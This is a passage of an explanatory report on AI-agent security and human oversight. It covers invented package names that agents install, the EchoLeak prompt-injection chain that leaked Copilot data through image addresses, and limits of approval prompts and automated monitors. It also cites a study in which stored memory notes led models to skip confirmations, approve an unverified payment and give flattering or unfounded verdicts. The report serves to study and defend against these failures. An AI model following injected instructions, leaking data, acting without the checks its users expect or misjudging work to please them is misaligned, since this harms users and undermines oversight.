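The instructions used npx, a command that runs a package and offers to download it first if it is missing. Eriksen published an empty package called react-codeshift, which was downloaded about 74 times on the first day. That is normal, because security scanners and mirror sites fetch everything new. Downloads of an unused package then usually drop to zero, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen concluded that agents were following the instructions. That is the most likely explanation, although download counts don't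 include who made the request, and some may have come from people who ran the command themselves.

That package was harmless and got only a few downloads a day, but an earlier one got far more. In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a non-existent Python package called huggingface-cli and uploaded an empty package under that name. Durnas reports that it got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and that Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

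In the react-codeshift case, a model invented the package name by mistake, people copied the file because it looked like documentation, and agents elsewhere acted on it, all without anyone directing the outcome. The model that wrote the instructions didn't need tools because the agents that read them had their own. The 237 copies are now public, so future models may learn the name from them. If Churilov is right about tutorials and forum posts, other shared names began in a similar way.

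### Flaws in code that works

An invented package name produces an error until someone registers a package under that name, but a security flaw may produce no visible sign. Liu and colleagues traced 484,366 problems to AI-written commits. Nearly 90% made the code harder to maintain, and the rest were bugs or security issues. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project.

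CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that details irrelevant to a coding task can affect how many flaws a model writes. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, on 50 coding tasks. It paired each task with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions, which differed in whom the code was for, and ran each pairing five times, making 30,250 prompts. A second model graded each answer's security from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

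DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. The model gave 250 answers to each version of the instructions, so the difference is about 20 answers. With 121 versions, some would score well above average by chance. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement led to significantly less secure code, but its description of the method does not mention any correction for testing so many versions.

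CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected the quality of its code. In that case, the steering would come from the training objective, though nobody intended it. CrowdStrike acknowledges that this explanation is a guess.

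An attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed. *gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes how a small team compared two of the trigger phrases with a control on 20 tasks and found no noticeable difference. The team also found none when it used simpler yes-or-no grading, or when it ran a separate set of 282 tasks with an automated code scanner in place of the grading model. It warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design and that no one on the team had a background in security. The first test was also weak because it had only 100 answers per condition, too few to reliably detect a difference of eight percentage points. Its grader also marked 85% of the control answers as vulnerable, which left little room for the trigger phrases to increase that rate.

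A related study, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), tested whether mentioning an industry such as defence or nuclear power in a prompt affects the generated code. It also found no effect. In 5,355 trials, scanners flagged 14.0% of programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study did not include politically sensitive groups or places, so it doesn't directly contradict CrowdStrike. For now, the DeepSeek-R1 finding comes from only one company's test and should count as unconfirmed.

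### What the remedies miss

Checking that a package exists before installing it, the standard advice, does not show that it is the right package. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that models wrongly suggest and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is called tabula-py, while tabula formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. The check also fails to catch an attacker who has already registered an invented name, because the package then exists.

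Checking package names against a registry also raises false alarms. Code for Ember, a framework for building websites, correctly refers to `@ember/service`, which has no registry entry of its own because it comes inside a larger package. When Schipper checked the 34 package names that coding agents had proposed on one computer in a month, the only one missing from the registries was a private tool Schipper had written.

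*Names Can Hurt* (2026), by Raj and Sahu, therefore adds a classifier that also uses a package's registry details. According to Schipper, half of the invented names the system flagged belonged to packages that already existed, and the plain lookup had missed all of them. But the system checks only code blocks, so it would miss install commands in the surrounding text, where Spracklen and colleagues found that models sometimes put them.

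Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when. This would flag a package that an unknown account registered recently, but it would also flag packages from honest newcomers, and an attacker can wait until the package is no longer new. The malicious package indexed-btree first appeared on npm in June 2026, three months before The Hacker News reported on it. Spracklen and colleagues add that attackers can write convincing documentation and set up fake project pages, which may fool even a careful developer.

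Asking a second model whether a package exists is a weak check if both models would invent the same name. However, Spracklen and colleagues found that some models could identify their own invented names with about 80% accuracy when asked afterwards. They also fine-tuned a model on examples without invented names, which cut the rate of such names by more than 80% but noticeably lowered the quality of its code.

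Developers can isolate new code by running it on a disposable machine that has no passwords and no internet connection. This doesn't require them to recognise a bad package. The malware in indexed-btree sent details of the infected computer to a Slack channel and a Telegram bot, and downloaded the rest of its code from a blockchain, so having no connection would have stopped it at that stage. But much useful work needs real data or a network connection, and the protection ends when the developer moves the code to the system it was written for.

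None of this helps with flawed code that uses genuine packages. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1 build a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, with a sign-up form, a database and an administrator's page, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Running the code in isolation would not have revealed the problem, because nothing goes wrong until strangers can reach the site. Someone has to examine the code, and automated scanners are only a partial substitute. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran manually reviewed 90 programs from categories in which two scanners had reported no flaws, and found 24 vulnerable.

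## The person who approves: a test with 1,053 reviewers

When a coding agent shows an approval prompt before each command, the model inside it is formally an adviser. It may propose a command that deletes a folder, but the command doesn't run until a person clicks "approve". The protection this gives depends on how often people refuse commands that should not run.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a large test of this using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The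 vendor recorded each tester's choice.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. If such a command would do $1,000 of damage without review, having one of the 1,053 testers review it lowers the expected damage to $864. Because the reviewer usually lets the command through, whatever led the model to produce it, whether an error or an outsider's instructions, still largely determines what happens.

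The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. Some of the decline may come from differences between testers with short and long sessions, since the article does not say whether the timing of the swap was random. Fatigue also cannot explain all the misses, because testers early in their sessions already approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

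Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which another language model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. Gwern predicted this removal of the human reviewer in 2016.

### How far to trust the test

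The reviewers were not working on their own code, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task should also be easier to notice than one that arises naturally from the work. It is hard to say which of these effects is larger.

A catch rate is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The August article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote then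 that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in the test, and it published the result to explain a change to that product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. OpenAI, a competitor, describes similar habits among users of its own coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people approve commands without fully understanding them because they are tired, lack expertise or both. OpenAI was also introducing an automated reviewer, so it had the same commercial interest.

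*Are You Sure?*, an academic study by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result. Of 303 people who did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, only 8.6% noticed the attack. The exact figure of 13.6% may not hold in other settings, but people probably still miss most of what they are supposed to catch.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts, but this rate doesn't show how carefully they review, because most commands are safe. If two in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet it rejected 90.3% of the artificial cases of overstepping that Trębacz and colleagues tested it on. The experiment is therefore needed to measure how carefully people review.

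As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers this practically equivalent, because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, so in those sessions the agent was not even formally an adviser.

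People let AI agents act without asking largely because of the number of approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Writing rules in advance could cut that number, but it did not improve protection in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among participants who first wrote rules, because they mostly chose the rule "ask me" and then said yes when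 the assistant asked.

### Why people examine plans more than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run individual commands.

Part of the reason is that users see a plan once, before the work begins, and it describes in ordinary language what the agent will do. They can compare it with what they wanted. Rejecting a plan takes little effort, usually leads to a better one, and doesn't interrupt work in progress the way rejecting a command does. Anthropic introduced this feature partly because users stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

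A command is also harder to judge because its text may not reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Similarly, an install command with an invented package name looks just like one with a real name.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

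Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the malicious requests. With a prompt that repeated the user's original restriction and spelled out the consequence of the action, they approved 24%. Most of this improvement came from the extra information, since a plain log of the same facts brought the rate down to 32.5%. The difference between 32.5% and 24% could be due to chance.

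The volunteers also took longer to judge the better prompt, a median of 33 seconds against 16. At that pace, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours. The volunteers had no other work to do, and on average half the requests they saw were malicious. In real use such requests are rare, and people are worse at finding rare things, which researchers who study X-ray screening call the low-prevalence effect. This effect may help explain why people caught 45% of malicious requests with a conventional prompt in this study but only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

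The 39% rejection rate may mostly reflect people correcting the agent's direction, so it does not show that they would notice danger in a plan. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a software project. The agent tried to delete the shared copies on the server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. A plan to clean up old branches would have looked reasonable, because the danger was in the command that carried it out.

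### What developers say they review

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

The survey also asked how often developers approve seven types of action without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. The share who often did so for at least one type was 61% among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the others, which is not a clear difference.

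Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because developers can open a diff, which shows the lines that changed, and return to it later. To answer an approval prompt, they have to predict what an action will do while they are in the middle of other work. The action may also leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected diffs did report reviewing several types of action more closely.

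Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. A survey taken at one time cannot show what caused it, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

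These habits are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible. Some developers may also supervise by watching the agent's output and interrupting when necessary, as 57% said they do. That works for a slow mistake, but an interruption may come too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied the same problem in cockpits long before coding agents existed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

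*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew the gauges in front of them were always right.

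Across all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, getting 89% correct against 84% for those without it. Relying on a good aid usually improves results, which makes the habit hard to break. Users of a coding agent whose commands are nearly always harmless learn to rely on it in the same way. They may even be worse off than the students, because an approval prompt often contains nothing like a gauge to check the command against.

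In a second experiment, Skitka found that adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling participants in training that they must verify. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

Expertise partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

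### Adding more reviewers

An organisation might respond by requiring several people to approve each command. If each person misses 86.4% of dangerous commands and their misses are independent, three people all miss

0.864 × 0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.645

or about 64% of them. It would take about 15 such reviewers to match the classifier's 89%.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that when one reviewer misses a command, another reviewer is no more likely to miss it. In practice, a command that looks harmless to one person tends to look harmless to the next. In the extreme case, everyone recognises the same 13.6% of commands and nobody recognises the rest, so three reviewers catch no more than one would.

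People may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people searched simulated mammograms one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching, while those who could not see them showed no sign of loafing. In both arrangements, pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second reviewer can be worth having. But in Skitka's simulated flights, two-person crews made as many errors as individuals.

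Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of independence between a person and the classifier. The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

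If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and 110 would still have run.

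## A reply that sends data when displayed: the EchoLeak flaw

An approval prompt gives a person the chance to stop a command, but some replies have an effect before anyone reads them, because displaying them sends a request over the internet.

To load a page or a picture, a browser sends the full address to the server that hosts it, and websites commonly log these requests, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Suppose the shop's assistant ends a reply with a picture whose address is `pictures.example/limit-50.png`. To display the reply, the clerk's browser requests "limit-50.png" from that site. The site receives the request even if the picture doesn't exist, so whoever runs the site can read the shop's refund limit in the log.

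Many chat windows load pictures in this way. Language models usually format their replies in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn plain text into headings, links or images. When a model writes the Markdown for an image, the chat window sends a network request to load it, without a tool call. Unlike the link in the demonstration NIST described, an image loads without a click.

Developers have known about this for years. A security researcher at Embrace The Red reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, and also to Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot had the same flaw (*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*). Dozens of AI products have since turned out to have it.

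### From an email to a stranger's server

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. As Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out, it could not send an email on its own. An outsider could still get data out of it in four steps:

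1. The outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Software around the model searches the employee's emails and files for relevant material and adds what it finds, including the outsider's email, to the model's input.
3. The model follows the instructions. It writes an answer that includes an image address, with a sensitive detail from the rest of its input copied into the address.
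4. The window that displays the answer loads the image automatically, which delivers the detail to the outsider's server.

According to Aim Labs' page *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Copilot's answer did not mention the outsider's email, and the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

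Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. However, the employee does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as an AI agent, but this attack did not need an agent because the model only had to produce text. If the window had displayed its answer as plain text, no data would have reached the attacker.

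EchoLeak got past three defenses that Microsoft had in place against attacks of this kind: a classifier to catch malicious instructions in incoming text, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the window could load images.

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Gruss considered five months very long for such a fix and thought part of the delay was because the problem was so new to Microsoft's teams.

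No real attack is known to have used EchoLeak, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Aim, which sells protection against such attacks, presented it as a new class of flaw. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considered it a more elaborate version of a problem that had already appeared in a dozen products. He thinks the same problem arises whenever a system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out.

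### How much fits in an address

The amount of data that an address can carry is easy to calculate. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If a model can choose n characters freely, and each can be any of k symbols, the characters carry up to

n × log₂ k bits

Capital and small letters, the ten digits, the hyphen and the underscore make 64 symbols, so each character can carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits. An address with 100 free characters can therefore carry 100 × 6 = 600 bits.

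The low-bandwidth oracle of 2017 can answer only "yes" or "no", which gives 1 bit per answer, so it would need 600 answers to convey 600 bits. Its answers also go to the person who asked, while the 600 bits here go to whoever runs the server.

Leaking far fewer than 600 bits can do damage. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, which is about 20 bits, so four characters can carry it. A model that copies out English words uses the space less efficiently, but 100 characters still hold most passwords or the subject line of an email. A reply can also contain several images, and ten images with 100 free characters each could carry 6,000 bits.

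### Other places that load addresses

Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can also send data when they display a message. When someone posts a link, the app often requests the full address, just as a click would, so it can show a preview with the page's title and a small picture. This is mostly harmless when people choose the links, but many people now talk to AI agents through these apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that if an outsider's instructions lead the agent to write a link containing private data, the preview sends that data as soon as the message arrives.

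PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, had this weakness by default when used through Telegram. Changing one setting turns the previews off. Willison (2024) had described the same risk in Slack in August 2024, along with an option that lets developers switch off previews for the messages their software posts, but developers had to know that they needed it.

Email programs load images too. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent, could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026) reports in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that those messages could contain external images, so data could leave when the user opened a message.

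Even after EchoLeak was fixed, Copilot itself could still leak data through an image address. *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by another security company, Varonis, describes a flaw in the version of Copilot that searches a company's data. The attack needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contained instructions that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address, and the browser then loaded the image. Email subject lines alone can be valuable to an attacker because they often contain security codes. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Varonis advises developers to clean an answer before any of it appears on screen, since a browser can load an image while the rest of the answer is still arriving.

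On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, each of which started with an email. One sent the data out through an image address, another through a link to a saved file and the third through code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, notes that the same team exposed EchoLeak and quotes the team's view that "too little progress has been made."

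### Stopping the instructions or stopping the request

Reddy and Gujral recommend that developers try both to keep an outsider's instructions from steering the model and to keep the model's text from causing a request. For the first, they suggest filtering text from outside the organisation for known tricks and marking it so that the model can treat it only as information. According to Aim Labs, customers could also set Copilot to ignore outside emails, though it would then be less useful to anyone who deals with the public.

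Filters have to be extremely good to be worth relying on, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and each email's chance of getting through is independent, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Willison therefore thinks the easiest remedy is usually to remove the route by which data can leave.

*Silent Egress* supports this for a related case, an agent with tools. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had an agent summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions to send out a secret. The agent leaked it in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful leaks, because the agent sent the secret in a separate request and its summary looked normal. Restricting which sites the agent could contact worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. The agent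 ran on a small model, and the experimenters had placed the secret directly in its input, so the 89% can't be used to estimate how often commercial products would leak.

The simplest way to stop the request is to load no outside images. Microsoft did roughly this for its Bing chatbot in May 2023. Users lose some useful pictures, and ordinary links still send data when someone clicks on them. The block also protects only the window where the developer applies it.

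A less drastic option is to allow images only from a list of trusted sites. This fails if a trusted site passes requests on to other sites, as many legitimate sites do. A site on the list can also record what it receives and show it to an outsider. Willison describes how the email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could collect private emails as entries in a form. Salesforce, a maker of business software, kept a site on its list after the site's registration expired. Researchers registered the name and received customer data on their server. Both companies have since fixed these problems.

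A longer list of allowed sites gives attackers more to exploit, while a shorter one blocks more legitimate pages. OpenAI adds that frequent warnings about blocked pages can teach people to click through without thinking, much as Claude Code's users do with approval prompts.

### Loading only addresses that are already public

In January 2026, OpenAI described a different rule for ChatGPT. The company runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the software either tells the model to try another site or warns that the link may contain information from the conversation and lets the user decide whether to open it.

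Unlike a list of trusted sites, which limits who receives the message, OpenAI's rule limits what the message can be. If a model copies someone's login code into an address, a crawler has almost certainly never seen that address, whichever site it points to. The rule therefore blocks it from loading automatically, even when it belongs to a reputable site that forwards requests. The rule would also have stopped the image load in EchoLeak if the window had applied it.

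OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address. A page whose address passes the check may still be false or contain malicious instructions, and a model that follows those instructions can mislead its user in its reply. When an address fails the check, the outcome may again depend on how carefully a person reads a warning.

Both OpenAI and Embrace The Red acknowledge a gap in even the narrow promise. A model can leak data through its choice of which public address to load. If an outsider's site has 36 pages in the crawler's records, one for each letter and digit, the outsider can instruct the model to spell out a word by loading the matching pages in order. Each load then carries log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, so sending 600 bits takes more than 100 loads instead of one. That is a large improvement, but four loads would still be enough to leak a six-digit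 code. With 4,096 public pages, each load would carry 12 bits, and two loads would be enough for the same code.

Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address twice in a session. This would help most if the requests also arrived out of order, which can happen. The outsider would then learn only which of the 36 pages the agent had loaded, which is at most 36 bits of information. That is too little to leak most documents but more than enough to leak the login code.

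A similar attack has worked against Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Claude's tool for loading pages accepted only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already loaded. Willison reports that in 2026 Ayush Paul used such links to lead Claude through a site letter by letter, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following these links. The attack would be harder but still possible under OpenAI's rule, because the crawler would need to have recorded the site's pages beforehand.

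Developers also have to apply such a rule everywhere the model's text appears. Embrace The Red found that ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked an earlier version of OpenAI's protection, and warns that some developers at the company may not know about the new one. The places that need protection may include some outside the product. PromptArmor describes an app that identified a malicious reply and blocked it before the user saw it. The app's developer could later open the flagged conversation on OpenAI's platform to investigate, but the platform displayed the reply with its image, which sent the user's data to the attacker.

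## Notes a model leaves for its later sessions

The image address in EchoLeak took effect as soon as a window displayed the answer. A note that a model saves to persistent memory may have no effect for weeks and then affect someone who has never seen it.

The model writes a note, software stores it, a later session loads it, and the model uses it in an answer. Some systems load every note at the start of a session, while others load only those that a search finds relevant.

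A note that a model saves can change its later answers, even when the answer it gave at the time was harmless. Suppose a clerk asks the shop's assistant whether to refund a 5-dollar mug, and adds that there is no need to mention receipts for something so cheap. The assistant correctly replies that a refund is fine, but it saves the note "no need to mention receipts" without recording that this applied to a cheap item. A month later, its answer about refunding a 400-dollar television leaves out the receipt check. A reviewer would have approved the first answer, and tests run with an empty memory would not reveal the second error because it depends on the saved note.

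### The same task with and without memory

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of effect in five Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each experiment starts with an ordinary conversation in which a user makes a reasonable request. The model writes a note about it, or the experimenters keep the transcript. They then load this memory into a new session and give the model a task to which the earlier request does not apply. The same model also does the task without any memory. The right response is the same in both cases, so a rise in harmful behaviour must come from the memory.

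Two definitions make "does not apply" precise. Let H be the original conversation and m the note the model writes from it. The scope of the conversation, sc(H), is the set of situations in which the user's request holds. The scope of the note, sc(m), is the set of situations its wording covers. If a user says "no need to check with me" while the model deletes a scrap file, sc(H) contains that deletion and perhaps a few like it. If the model then writes "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions", sc(m) contains every action the model might take.

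A model overgeneralizes when writing if its note covers situations that the history does not. It overgeneralizes when reading if it acts on the note in a situation the note doesn't cover, for example by taking a note about scrap files as permission to change a payment. Replacing the note with a transcript helps to tell the two apart. A transcript records the history itself, so it covers exactly the situations the history does, and any unwarranted action that follows must come from overgeneralizing when reading.

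Leaving a condition out of a note can cause a lot of harm, even if the model follows its notes exactly. Suppose acting without asking is right in only one kind of situation, which makes up 5% of later tasks. If the note includes that condition, following it does no harm. If the note omits it, the model also acts without asking in the other 95% of tasks, so the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to 95%.

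### From routine chores to payments

The first experiments used models with tools. A user asked for one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the model finished the chore and wrote a note. Later it faced one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In 200 of them, the model would find a reason to check with the user first if it looked around. In the other 100, it would find the problem if it ran an optional test.

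Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. The instructions in every session told the model to be careful with irreversible actions. The notes also led the models to skip tests that would not have bothered the user.

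In one task, the user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply the settings for a month-end payment run. The settings would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, the model raised the problem in all ten runs, but when it had a note from an earlier session about deleting test results, it applied the settings in all ten.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. For the 100 tasks from everyday life in which the model should have checked with the user, the rates of unsafe action were:

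| Model | No memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

### Notes that change only a judgment

The experiments that matter most for advisory models involved no tools. The model's only output was an opinion on someone's work.

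In one version, the user described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. The user also mentioned a hobby in which criticism would hurt. In the other version, the user described a setback caused by earlier feedback that had failed to point out errors, and asked for rigour. Each model wrote ten notes for each version. In later sessions, a user asked for comments on unrelated work.

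Models were more lenient when they had notes from earlier sessions in which users had asked for kindness. Opus 4.7 missed the error in 21.8% of 992 incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 15.6% without memory, and Sonnet 4.6 missed it in 29.3%, up from 22.0%. Missed errors in mathematics rose significantly in four of the five Claude models, and missed fallacies in arguments rose significantly in three. When the models had to choose between the user's poem and a better one, all of them chose the user's poem more often with the notes than without, by 26 to 35 percentage points.

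In one example, the user's solution incorrectly simplified 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. Without memory, Opus 4.7 missed the error in two of ten replies. With notes from earlier requests for kindness, it missed the error in nine of ten, and one reply praised the solution as clean and correct.

Notes written after requests for rigour had a larger effect in the opposite direction. On 40 sound arguments, Opus 4.7 claimed to find a flaw about 1% of the time without memory and 60% of the time with these notes. The rate with notes was 65% for Sonnet 5, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. All five Claude models also gave lower grades to strong olympiad proofs. The effect may have been larger because 92% of the notes about rigour contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with about 48% of the notes about kindness.

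Opus 4.7 hardly ever called the same arguments flawed without the notes. Some of the new criticism may still be fair by a demanding standard, because a short argument can be sound and leave gaps. The experiment tested these notes only on sound work, so it doesn't show how many more real errors they would help a model catch. The exact percentages could also shift, because there were only ten notes of each kind per model.

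An approval prompt would not help here, because there is no action to approve. The student sees a confident verdict, with no sign that a remark about a failed exam influenced it. Nobody asked for false praise or false criticism, and no outsider was involved, so error best fits the case among the possible sources of steering. Training that rewards pleasing the user may also contribute.

Stored preferences can also lead a model to leave something out of its answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that one line about a preference for brevity cut the median answer of Google's Gemini from 482 words to 38. Across the models tested, answers written with such a line missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often. Most of this increase came from the answers being shorter, since the gap between answers of the same length was only 3 points. When one DeepSeek model had a note that the user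 was anxious, its written reasoning included a decision to withhold specific information because of the user in 61% to 78% of cases, compared with 1% for a neutral note. The study measured omissions and did not show that anyone came to harm.

### Why reading the notes was not enough

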